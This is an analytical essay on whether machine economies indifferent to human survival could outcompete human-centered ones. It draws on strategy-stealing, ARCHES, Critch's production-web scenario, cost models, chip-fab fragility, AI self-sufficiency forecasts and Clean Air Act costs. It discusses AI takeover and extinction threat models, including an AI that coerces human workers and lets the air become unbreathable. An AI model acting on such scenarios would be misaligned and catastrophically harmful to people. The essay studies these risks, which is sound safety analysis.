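# Human physical fragility in competition between human-centered and machine-centered economies

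## Why human bodies may be a disadvantage in competition with machines

People can live only in a narrow range of conditions, with oxygen, clean water, food, a bearable temperature and some protection from poison and disease. Computers and robots need electricity, materials and repair, and many of them work in places that would kill a person within minutes. While people do most of the work in an economy, this difference has little effect on who gets rich, because every employer depends on living workers. If artificial intelligence (AI) enabled machines to do nearly all work, including building more machines, an economy could grow without keeping anyone alive, and an owner who did keep people alive would have an expense that a rival could avoid.

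Writers on AI risk use the term "human fragility" for the disadvantage that human bodies may create in competition with machines. A human-centered owner is a person, firm or state whose AI works for the good of living people, and who therefore has to keep them alive and well. A growth maximizer is an owner, or an AI acting for itself, that aims only to expand its resources and gives no weight to human survival. Even if both have equally good machines, the human-centered owner also has to pay for habitability, the conditions under which people can live without special equipment. If habitability costs a lot, the growth maximizer pulls ahead even when the human-centered owner makes no mistakes, but fragility may hardly matter to the outcome if the cost is low.

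### Copying the rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a simple argument that humans should be able to keep their share of influence when competing with AI. He imagined a world in which unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Suppose the humans form 99 groups, and each group is just as skilled at gaining influence as the AI. Nothing then favors the AI over any single group, so all 100 competitors can expect equal shares, and people as a whole should keep about 99 percent. The argument rests on what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence has an equally effective counterpart for a similarly sized group of people. For example, if the AI's best plan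 is to buy desert land and cover it with solar panels, people can do that too and decide later how to spend the proceeds.

The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, *n* players each choose an action and then divide a fixed total of 1 among themselves. The game is symmetric, so swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows the policy (a set of probabilities over actions) of everyone outside it. Taylor proved that the coalition can then secure at least (k−1)/k of the total in expectation. It forms k−1 teams, each as large as the opposing group, and each team independently plays the opponents' policy. Any members left over can do anything. Because k groups are now playing the same policy, symmetry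 gives them equal expected shares, so the opponents can expect no more than 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives the 99 percent.

Narrow majorities do worse. A coalition with 60 percent of the players can count on only half the total, and in some games it can't do any better. For example, suppose five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger camp pays a dollar into a pot that the smaller camp shares. Two allies who pick different colors will always come out ahead of the other three, who together lose at least 50 cents whatever they choose. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring when the sides are close in size than in Christiano's example, where the split is 99 to 1.

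Taylor also doubted that copying is as easy in life as in the game. What an actor should do to gain resources depends on its position and what it already has, so an imitator would have to copy a rule for turning circumstances into a plan. Taylor did not see an obvious way to infer that rule from a rival's behavior.

The fixed total is a more serious restriction, since real conflicts can destroy what the parties are fighting over. Suppose there are two players, A and B. B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A values its own win at 3, a win by B at 2, and the ruin of both at 0. A moves first, then B, and each may surrender, pass, or press a button that gives the presser a 60 percent chance of victory and both players a 40 percent chance of ruin. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. On B's turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing is worth 1.5, so B will press.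 A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders on the first move, even though it has the same button and odds as B, because it much prefers defeat to ruin and B is indifferent between them. A human-centered owner is in a similar position if its rival can tolerate a wrecked planet.

### Human fragility among eleven failures

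Christiano treated strategy-stealing as a plausible default but listed eleven ways it could fail. AI may be hard to align, in which case only actors with simple, easily checked goals get AI that serves them. Corporations and governments may be just as hard to align, and values may drift between generations. People have to stay in touch with a world full of skilled manipulators, and some values may be easier to argue for than others. Negotiators can threaten to destroy things, reckless groups can run risks that everybody shares, and groups with simple goals may find it easier to act together. Christiano also mentioned some strange possibilities involving simulated civilizations, and the fact that people want a great deal besides influence.

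Human fragility can be a disadvantage for an AI aligned with people. The AI will try to keep them alive because they want to live, and because they may also need to be around to work out what they want in the long run and tell the AI. An opponent that doesn't have to protect people can exploit this by threatening to wreck the ecosystems they rely on or to release an engineered plague, which would be a poor threat against a factory full of robots.

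Protecting human bodies can't be postponed, unlike most of the other things people care about. Someone who wants the far future to be full of happy lives could, in principle, expand as fast as any growth maximizer for thousands of years and then spend the resources on happiness, losing almost no competitiveness. But people always need breathable air, so a human-centered owner has to use resources to maintain it during the competition, when those resources would otherwise be compounding.

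Christiano qualified the point in three ways. Machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, which may turn out to be a greater or lesser liability than human reliance on ecosystems. In an extreme case, an owner could put people into storage and revive them later, though most people would be very unhappy with a world where that was necessary. And a majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from carrying it out.

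That last qualification matters a lot when the human side is much larger. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, an exchange about how to defend against dangerous AI, describes the same choice as one between armoring the sheep and hunting down the wolves. Armor is preferable where it is feasible, but societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armor. Stopping a growth maximizer with 1 percent of the world's resources looks manageable. Stopping one as large as the human side may mean a war, and then the resources needed to protect people matter again.

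### The Human Fragility Argument

Christiano's fourth item concerns deliberate action by an opponent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020), makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on hostile intent. It defines an AI technology as "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, farming and industry included, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all wanted to. Such a technology need not be smarter than people in every respect. Critch and Krueger compare it with a virus, which can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

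The argument begins with what humans need to survive: oxygen in the atmosphere, liquid water, the absence of many compounds that are noxious to breathe or drink, suitable radiation, air pressure and temperature, and a supply of complex, digestible food. A significant change in any one of these conditions would be enough to kill everyone. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only with the help of machines.

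Next comes the scale of the change. By definition a prepotent technology alters the whole planet and keeps on altering it. Its early effects might be harmless, but many kinds of change, if they go on compounding, eventually cross one of the limits. Critch and Krueger concede that any particular route to extinction is unlikely. Their point is that there are many routes, and one is enough. Some arithmetic shows how this works. If there were seven conditions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. (Independence is generous to the argument. An economy that poisons the water is probably also one that neglects the air, and the more the failures come together, the lower the total.)

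From this, Critch and Krueger conclude that most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable, and that deploying prepotent AI with no effort to make it safe would probably lead to one of them. They argue that an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI would most likely be deadly to people, just as an "arbitrarily generated planet" would be.

The comparison with a randomly chosen planet is the weakest step in the argument. Such a planet need not resemble Earth in any respect, whereas an economy of machines, however reckless, would start from Earth as it is, with liquid oceans and air that is one-fifth oxygen, and would change only the conditions its activities affect. Digging, smelting, building and generating power release heat, dust and chemicals and take up land, but they don't obviously alter the air pressure. Counting the possible states of the planet is therefore of little use in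 predicting where it would end up. That requires knowing which conditions a real industrial economy disturbs, how fast, and how far it would go before it ran into limits of its own. The comparison is stronger if growth goes on so long that the starting point hardly matters, since a planet covered in machinery could well be as unfit for people as one chosen at random.

Critch and Krueger come close to making this objection. They write that the chance of survival depends on the distribution from which the technology is drawn, which depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They leave open how much effort would be enough, and cite two bodies of research that point in opposite directions. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that tightly coupled, complex systems fail catastrophically by default, while studies of highly reliable organizations have found hazardous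 systems that ran for decades without incident. Their conclusion gives a reason to expect that neglect would be fatal, but it applies only where nobody makes any effort.

### Two economies

Critch (2021) later put the danger in economic terms in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, with a story about companies that adopt software to assist their managers. The software turns out to be able to do the managers' jobs, and companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. Together with new robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. For years it supplies people with cheap goods and gives them few grounds to sue. By the time people see that the companies' objectives don't include human survival,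 they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen that people need then gradually run out, because the production web can do without them.

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, distinguishes between a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy consists of the industries needed, at some scale, to create and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship. The two currently depend on each other, since miners need food and farmers need tractors. Automation could end the machine economy's dependence on the human economy, and Critch expects that the machine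 economy would then flourish while the human economy languished. In 2024 he put the chance that this process leads to human extinction at about 50 percent, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040, in addition to a 35 percent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities. These estimates are his own judgment and are far higher than many other researchers would give.

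The production web story does not explain why companies would let oxygen run short when their own shareholders need it to breathe. If a company's AI really does what its owners want, and the owners are running short of oxygen, it should put as much effort into supplying oxygen as into making steel. The whole problem can therefore seem to be only a matter of making AI obedient.

Critch thinks obedient AI would not be enough to preserve the oxygen humans need, because some owners won't ask for it. He calls the acceptance of machines as humanity's replacement "successionism" and traces it to motives including selfishness, short-sightedness, misanthropy, and affection for AI as a kind of offspring. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, feel all right about causing human extinction in pursuit of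 other goals. He expects a similar share of people in general to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy while it makes them more powerful. His informal impression is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but a true share of zero would be surprising. An obedient AI working for an owner who accepts these outcomes would be a very capable growth maximizer.

Owners who do care about people may still be unable to protect them. In one version of the production web story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. Pollution also crosses borders. An expert essay published by the research center Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes some companies and governments that keep control of their own AIs but can't protect their people from the pollution and war that uncontrolled AIs produce.

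How serious Critch's worry is depends on how fast a minority indifferent to people would outgrow everyone else. If caring for people takes up little of an economy's output, a group that starts with a few percent of the world's resources stays at a few percent for a very long time, and governments have ample time to deal with it. The worry is serious if care takes up a large share, even when every machine does exactly what its owner says.

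### Proportional, fixed and delay costs

A small model shows which costs matter most. Two owners start at the same size K, use the same technology and reinvest everything they earn. The growth maximizer grows at rate g, so its size after time t is K·e^(gt). Its doubling time D is ln 2 / g, and after N doublings it is 2^N times its original size. The human-centered owner would grow at the same rate if it didn't have to protect people.

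Suppose protection has a proportional cost, such as a filter in every new factory, that takes a constant share h of growth however large the economy becomes. If the rival grows at rate g, the human-centered owner grows at (1−h)g and keeps falling further behind. If both start at the same size, the owner will have 2^(−hN) of the rival's size after the rival has doubled N times. With h at 2 percent, that is 87 percent after 10 doublings and 50 percent after 50.

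Suppose instead that the cost is fixed, so that it depends on the number of people and does not rise as the economy grows. A sealed, well-supplied city for a stable population would be an example. If the cost takes a share c of the first year's growth and the same absolute sum each year after that, the human-centered owner's size relative to the rival after N doublings is (1−c) + c·2^(−N). With c at 2 percent, the ratio falls to 99 percent after one doubling and eventually settles at 98 percent. The owner keeps paying the same sum, but its income grows until the sum is negligible. Fixed costs are dangerous mainly to small owners, because an owner whose entire initial growth goes to the cost (c = 1) never grows.

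Protecting people can require an owner to expand later or pause for a while. If a rival of the same size keeps growing with doubling time D, an owner who loses time d falls to 2^(−d/D) of the rival's size and stays at that ratio once both grow at the same rate again. A delay does more harm when the doubling time is shorter. In an economy that grows 3 percent a year and doubles about every 23 years, a one-year pause leaves the owner at 97 percent of the rival's size. In one that doubles every year, the same pause leaves the owner at 50 percent, and a five-year pause leaves the owner at 3 percent.

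| Kind of cost | Size relative to the rival | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: share h of growth | 2^(−hN) | h = 2%: 87% after 10 doublings, 50% after 50 |
| Fixed: starts at share c of growth | (1−c) + c·2^(−N) | c = 2%: about 98%, permanently |
| Delay: time d lost | 2^(−d/D) | d = 1 year: 97% if D = 23 years, 50% if D = 1 year |

Proportional costs are the only ones in this table that keep growing, but 50 doublings is growth by a factor of about a quadrillion. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, and an economy that grew from that level to using the entire output of the Sun would have doubled about 44 times. At h = 2 percent, the human-centered owner would fall behind during that expansion but still end up with 54 percent of its rival's size. Someone who reinvests 95 percent of income against a rival's 99 percent has a handicap of about 4 percent, and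 would still have 69 percent of the rival's size once the rival had grown ten-thousandfold.

A large initial lead also lasts a long time if the handicap is small. With 99 times the rival's resources and a 2 percent handicap, the human side would keep its lead for 331 doublings. If Critch's upper figure held for wealth as well as for people, and indifferent owners had a tenth of all resources, the 9-to-1 lead would last for 158 doublings at the same handicap. With a 20 percent handicap, it would last for only 16. So it matters a great deal whether protecting people takes 2 percent of growth or 20, and whether the loss is proportional at all, because a short delay during very fast growth can do more damage than centuries of a modest proportional loss.

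The model leaves out trade, law and force. Trade mostly helps the smaller party. An owner with half of a rival's resources is still as rich as before and may gain from trading with the rival, so a falling share of resources doesn't necessarily mean ruin. A falling share becomes dangerous if the larger owner can outbid the smaller one for necessities.

A government can remove the handicap by requiring both owners to pay for clean air. Both then grow at the rate (1−h)g and the ratio stays at 1, but both fall behind anyone outside the government's jurisdiction. Taxes can also transfer far more than 2 percent of growth from one owner to another.

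The effect of force is harder to put into a formula because it depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to cancel the harm an attacker can do with a given outlay. A majority may use force to stop a growth maximizer early on, while a growth maximizer that has pulled ahead may use it to end the competition. Even without an attack, a rival can cause harm that the formulas leave out, since they include only the cost to each owner of harm from its own activities. If the rival's smoke drifts over the border, the human-centered owner has to clean up after an economy it doesn't control, at a cost that grows with the rival's economy.

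## What machines depend on: the example of chip factories

The human fragility argument assumes that machines are hardier than humans. Christiano allowed that machine infrastructure might be the greater liability, and chip factories are the best evidence of this. A machine economy has to keep making new computers, which need chips from factories where a little dust or a moment without power can ruin the product.

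### What a chip factory needs

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A speck far smaller than a bacterium can spoil a chip, so the air must be much cleaner than people need. Under the international cleanroom standard, a cubic meter of Class 5 air may contain at most 3,520 particles half a micrometer across or larger. The limit for Class 9, which is close to ordinary room air, is about 35 million. Wafers often travel between machines in sealed pods where the air is even cleaner.

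The water has to be purer than drinking water, and a fab uses a great deal of it. According to its *2025 Sustainability Report*, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, took in 127 million cubic meters of tap water in 2025, 53 percent more than in 2021. That is enough to give about 116 million people three liters of drinking water a day for a year. The company used 153 liters for each layer of circuitry on a 12-inch wafer. In Hsinchu, where it has its headquarters, its plants use 14.8 percent of the regional supply.

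TSMC also used 30,990 gigawatt-hours of energy that year, nearly all of it electricity. This averages 3.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. The supply has to be steady because a short interruption can spoil wafers halfway through processing. Most of the company's plants are in Taiwan, where gas and coal dominate the grid, as the climate group TCAN points out. About a third of the island's liquefied natural gas comes from Qatar, according to Qatar Financial Centre's *Helium under pressure*.

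Chip factories depend on some materials and machines that have few sources or substitutes. Silicon crystals grow from a melt in a crucible, which has to be made of equally pure quartz because impurities in it can react with the melt (Tom's Hardware, *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*). By one estimate, up to 90 percent of the world's ultra-pure quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina (Mining Digital, *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies*). Helium carries heat away from chips during manufacture. Neon could replace it but might cost 10,000 times as much, a physicist told Marketplace (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML itself has more than 5,000 suppliers.

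### How chip production has coped with disruption

In 2021 Taiwan had its worst drought in more than half a century. TSMC brought in water by tanker truck and kept producing chips, while the government had shut off irrigation to about 74,000 hectares of farmland and paid rice farmers to leave their fields fallow. Chips earn far more per liter of water than rice does.

A power failure did more damage that same year. When a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February, Samsung had to shut down its fab in Austin, and production did not return to near normal until the end of March. Samsung put the loss at 300 to 400 billion won, roughly $300 million. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the same storm.

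Both quartz producers at Spruce Pine suspended work on September 26, 2024, ahead of Hurricane Helene. One of them, Sibelco, restarted production and shipments on October 10, according to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* (2024). An analyst quoted by Carolina Journal had estimated that two large wafer makers held about three months of inventory and a third held eight, so a two-week stoppage was unlikely to affect the fabs. It is therefore much weaker evidence of how much fabs depend on the mines than a year-long closure would have been.

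The helium shock of 2026 comes closer to one. In early March, Iranian attacks stopped production at Ras Laffan, the gas complex where Qatar had made about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters of helium the year before. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked exports. Prices rose by 40 to 100 percent, Tom's Hardware reported. More strikes that month did damage that will take years to repair and will cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Taiwan looked especially exposed because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, as Hsiao noted in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). The attacks also threatened the fuel supply for Taiwan's power stations.

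Chip factories kept running through the helium shortage. Ten weeks in, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found little effect on chipmakers' costs, partly because TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses and keeps large stocks. A plant that recovers 85 percent could offset a 30 percent cut in purchases by raising recovery to 89.5 percent. Buyers also found other sellers, and by July the United States had become the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). In November about 30 percent of world supply was still missing, but a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had heard of no plant closures.

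In October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials, and an official warned that it could be a "single point of failure", as St. John reported in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (2026).

Chip production is therefore sturdier than a list of its needs suggests. It has continued through weeks without its main source of quartz and eight months without a third of its helium. But nobody has seen what happens when an essential input disappears entirely for longer than stocks last. In every case, people did the recovery work by driving the water trucks, finding new suppliers and repairing the mines.

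### A severe solar storm

Unlike most natural hazards, a solar storm damages machines directly but does almost nothing to human bodies, because the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field shield people on the ground. The Sun sometimes throws off a vast cloud of magnetized gas, called a coronal mass ejection. When the cloud strikes the Earth's magnetic field, the field at ground level shifts quickly and induces an electric field in the ground. This electric field drives a nearly direct current through transmission lines and large transformers designed for alternating current. The transformer's iron core saturates during half of each cycle, so the transformer overheats and distorts the power it delivers.

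In March 1989, such currents brought down Quebec's grid for about nine hours and left 6 million customers without power, according to *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025). The most intense storm on record came in 1859, before power grids existed.

Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024) give the best current estimate for the United States in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*. They mapped 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines, calculated the current that a storm would drive through the transformers, and repeatedly simulated which substations would fail. A storm of the strength expected once in 250 years would cut power to about 5.7 million people and cost $2.04 billion a day, or 2 to 3 percent of daily US output. A once-in-a-century storm would cost $1.45 billion a day.

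The true cost is probably higher, because the model includes only overheated transformers and leaves out the cascading failures that can spread a local outage across a region. An earlier study assumed blackouts affecting 8 to 66 percent of the US population and estimated a cost of $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day. The newer model uses better physics, but when Oughton and colleagues compared its currents with measurements from a storm in May 2024, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.70.

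How long the power would stay off is even less certain, since replacing a transformer can take from days to more than a year. If the outage in the 250-year case lasted a year at the same daily cost, the total would be about $745 billion. In Britain, better forecasts and a more resilient grid could reduce the cost of a once-in-a-century storm from £15.9 billion with no precautions to £0.9 billion, according to an estimate cited in *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026).

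A machine economy could not last a week without electricity. A long blackout would also kill people, because hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators need power, but humanity lived without a grid until the late nineteenth century.

### What machines can survive and people can't

The fragility of chip production matters less to the competition than it might seem to, because a human-centered owner needs chips too. It buys the same pure water and helium as a growth maximizer, and a solar storm burns out its transformers too. These shared costs don't change the ratio between the two owners. Machine fragility favors the human side only if the damage stops chip production for good. The human-centered owner would then still have people who could rebuild, unlike a growth maximizer that had let its people die.

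Short of that, a fab needs clean air only within its own walls, and filtering a building is far easier than cleaning the air outside. So a growth maximizer that runs fabs has little reason to keep the outside air breathable. It could also save energy by treating less of its exhaust. TSMC treats waste gases in scrubbers that stand ready at 700 to 1,000 degrees Celsius, and letting the backup units cool down when idle saved 85 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.3 percent of the company's energy use. An owner who didn't care about the neighbors or the climate could leave out much of this equipment. Fabs can also operate where water is scarce. TSMC is expanding in the Arizona desert, where it is building a plant to reclaim nearly all of its wastewater.

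Machines can also survive interruptions in supply that would kill people. A robot without electricity can sit in a warehouse until somebody replaces the transformer, while a person dies within minutes without oxygen and within days without water. An owner can build a second fab on another continent and keep copies of the software at both sites. The 2021 Texas winter storm killed 246 people, whereas it stopped Samsung's Austin plant for about six weeks.

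A new fab takes years to build, and a copy of an AI is useless without a working computer to run it. At present, people also have to make repairs and turn the power back on.

### The people machines still need

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a milestone called self-sufficiency, which AI would reach once it could survive and keep growing its own population if every human died. It would have to run the mines, power plants, fabs and robot factories, and repair whatever broke. Cotra thought AI could plausibly reach this milestone within 5 to 10 years.

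The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in a conversation published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 10 years at better than even. Lee put the chance within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Lee doubts that today's machines come close to the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. He thinks durability is just as hard to achieve. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot that needs a new elbow motor from the factory every week isn't worth using. For most jobs, a cheaper, specialized machine can do 95 to 99 percent of the work and a person can do the rest. That remaining work still takes many people because it is scattered across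 mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles all over the world. Cotra suspects that the main limit on robots is their software, which could improve quickly and make even mediocre bodies useful.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers know which settings keep particular machines running. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip production is a bottleneck, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

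The case for Cotra's shorter estimate is strongest for thinking and planning, and weakest for the thousands of physical jobs that supply a chip factory. An annual count of how many people each stage of production still needs would be good evidence. Cotra would like to see such a count, but for now can only guess that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people.

*The Silicon Leash* argues that AI needs customers as well as workers, and so depends on far more people. If AI put most office workers out of a job, consumer spending would collapse, and so would investment in chips. This would be a serious problem for a chip industry that depended on consumer spending, but governments or the automated companies could order the chips instead.

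If Cotra's guess of tens of millions of workers is about right, today's machine economy is more fragile than humanity. It would stop within weeks without those workers, whereas humanity would survive without new chips, though people would be much poorer and many might die. A growth maximizer therefore has to pay for some habitability itself, since its workers need air and food. But those workers are only around 1 percent of humanity, so even now self-interest would not lead it to protect most people.

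Full automation would leave people more fragile than machines. Machines would still need power and pure materials, but they could stockpile, build spares and shut down until help came, which would no longer have to be human. People could be in danger well before full automation. Cotra and Lee both expect a stage at which AI does the thinking and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee believes this stage would still require far more than a few thousand people. Cotra warns that if the number ever fell to thousands, an AI could rely on people it coerced and people willing to help, and would have no practical need to keep the air breathable for anyone else.

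## The Clean Air Act: what cleaner air cost the American economy

The United States has more than fifty years of records on the cost of cleaning up industrial smoke, an expense that a growth maximizer could skip. In 1970 Congress passed the Clean Air Act, which required power plants, factories and carmakers to cut emissions. Clean air looks like a typical proportional cost, because every new factory adds more smoke.

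The Clean Air Act mainly improved people's health and lengthened their lives. Air pollution in 1970 killed many Americans early, but it didn't force anyone to abandon a city. At that scale of industry, just keeping the population alive would have cost much less, so what Americans paid is closer to the cost of keeping people healthy.

### How the law works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six common pollutants in outdoor air: carbon monoxide, lead, ozone, nitrogen dioxide, sulfur dioxide and particulate matter, which includes dust and soot. Each state must then write a plan for meeting the limits. Where the air exceeds a limit, anyone building a large new source of pollution needs a special permit. EPA may not consider cost when it sets or revises the limits. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) traces this rule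 to a 2001 Supreme Court decision.

Other parts of the law apply to particular machines. New plants have to meet emission standards based on the best available technology, and regulators do consider cost when setting these. The 1970 law also required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by 90 percent, which led them to adopt the catalytic converter. In 1990 Congress added technology-based rules for 189 toxic pollutants.

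The 1990 amendments also created a market in allowances to emit sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The government capped power plants' emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level, and gave out allowances for one ton each. A plant that emitted more than its allowances covered had to buy more from another plant or pay a fine. Suppose one plant can remove a ton for $100 and another for $600. If each has to remove a ton, the total cost is $700. If the first plant removes two tons and sells its spare allowance to the second for $300, the plants remove the same amount for $200, and both save money.

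### What the law cost and what it achieved

In 1990 Congress also ordered EPA to compare the law's costs with its benefits. The first study, sent to Congress in 1997 and now available online (EPA 2015), covers 1970 to 1990. It compares actual conditions with a model in which pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970. Complying with the law cost $523 billion in 1990 dollars, including 5 percent annual interest on earlier years' costs. National output over the same period, adjusted the same way, totaled roughly $130 trillion to $150 trillion, so compliance cost about 0.3 to 0.4 percent of output.

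EPA projected that the 1990 amendments would add about $65 billion in costs in 2020, in 2006 dollars, or another 0.4 percent of output. Together, the old and new rules cost a little under 1 percent of output.

Federal surveys of abatement spending give similar figures. In the early 1990s, the country spent just under 2 percent of its output on controlling all pollution, including sewage and garbage, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. About a third of that went to controlling air pollution. In 2005, the last year the Census Bureau ran its detailed survey, manufacturers spent $20.7 billion operating their pollution controls, less than half a percent of the value of the goods they shipped.

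The surveys become less reliable over time because managers must estimate, in effect, how much less they would spend if the law did not exist. That was easy in the early 1970s, but after twenty years of building cleaner plants, it is hard to say what a plant built without the law would have looked like. EPA acknowledged that the direct costs also leave out any harm to investment and innovation.

This spending reduced pollution a great deal. Between 1970 and 2025, American output grew by 349 percent while total emissions of the six main pollutants fell by 78 percent, according to EPA's *Air Quality*. Emissions per dollar of output therefore fell to about 5 percent of their 1970 level. Since 1980, sulfur dioxide emissions have fallen by 94 percent and lead emissions by 99 percent. In 2025, about 115 million people still lived in counties that exceeded at least one pollution limit, and some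 neighborhoods have far dirtier air than the national figures suggest.

Emissions from American manufacturing fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. In *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018) found that emissions fell mostly because factories made the same products with less pollution, and they credit regulation for most of the change. They found that moving dirty industries abroad explains little of the decline.

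### How the benefits depend on the value of a life

EPA estimated that the law's benefits from 1970 to 1990 were worth $22.2 trillion, or about 42 times its cost, with a range of 10.7 to 94.5 times. For the 1990 amendments, EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* gives a central benefit-cost ratio of more than 30 to 1, with a low estimate of 3 to 1 and a high estimate of 90 to 1.

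Most of these benefits are avoided deaths. Without the law, another 205,000 Americans would have died early in 1990 alone, according to EPA's *Retrospective Study*. To compare deaths with dollars, EPA used the "value of a statistical life", which it set at $4.8 million in 1990 dollars. The figure comes mainly from studies of the extra pay workers receive for taking risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed in return for $480, they receive $4.8 million in total and about one of them will die. The value therefore reflects how people trade money against small risks, not how much money they would accept in exchange for certain death.

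Preventing deaths from particles and lead accounts for $18 trillion of the $22.2 trillion in benefits, or 81 percent. EPA's scientific advisers wanted to see the total if the agency valued lost years of life instead of deaths, since air pollution kills mostly older people. At $293,000 per year of life, the benefits fell to $14.3 trillion, still 27 times the cost.

Even if avoided deaths counted for nothing, $4.2 trillion in benefits would remain, or 8 times the cost. Most of that comes from avoided cases of chronic bronchitis, which EPA valued at $260,000 each using surveys of what people would pay to avoid the disease. Without the bronchitis benefits too, the total would still be about 1.7 times the cost. The avoided deaths alone would have justified the expense even if a life were worth only $140,000. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the value of a life, but the law was worth its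 cost to Americans whatever that value is.

The number of deaths is also in doubt. EPA assumed that the correlations between pollution and death in health studies reflected cause and effect, and in 1997 other federal agencies disputed its methods for counting and valuing deaths. The assumption about cause and effect looks better today. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point to successive expert panels that found a causal link, and to studies in which life expectancy rose where particle pollution fell. EPA also assumed that no state, city or company would have cut pollution after 1970 without the federal law. That assumption is certainly too pessimistic, but it inflates the costs as well as the benefits.

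A growth maximizer would place no value on avoided deaths or bronchitis. Excluding human health and comfort, the benefits that EPA could value were mainly cleaner property and larger harvests. They came to less than $100 billion, under a fifth of what the law cost. Counting avoided corrosion and other damage to materials, which EPA could not price, would raise that figure, but a machine economy would have little use for the harvests. So the law would probably have been a loss for an owner who didn't care about people, even though its benefits to people were worth many times its cost.

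### Soot limits and the value of health in 2026

On January 12, 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The change came with a rule on gas turbines. EPA estimated the cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year but gave no dollar figure for health effects, Health Policy Watch reported.

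EPA said it stopped the valuations because its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). A spokesperson said the agency still considers health, and EPA has promised to resume the valuations once its models are good enough. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) noted that business groups had complained for years that rules on other pollutants, such as mercury, gave too much weight to the benefits of reducing soot.

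Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA has published ranges as well as single estimates for decades, and the 1997 study supports them, with estimated benefits of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion. They also point out that costs are uncertain, yet the turbine analysis covers that uncertainty in only six lines and still states the costs in dollars. Their position is stronger because a wide range describes an uncertain benefit better than a blank does, especially beside a precise cost.

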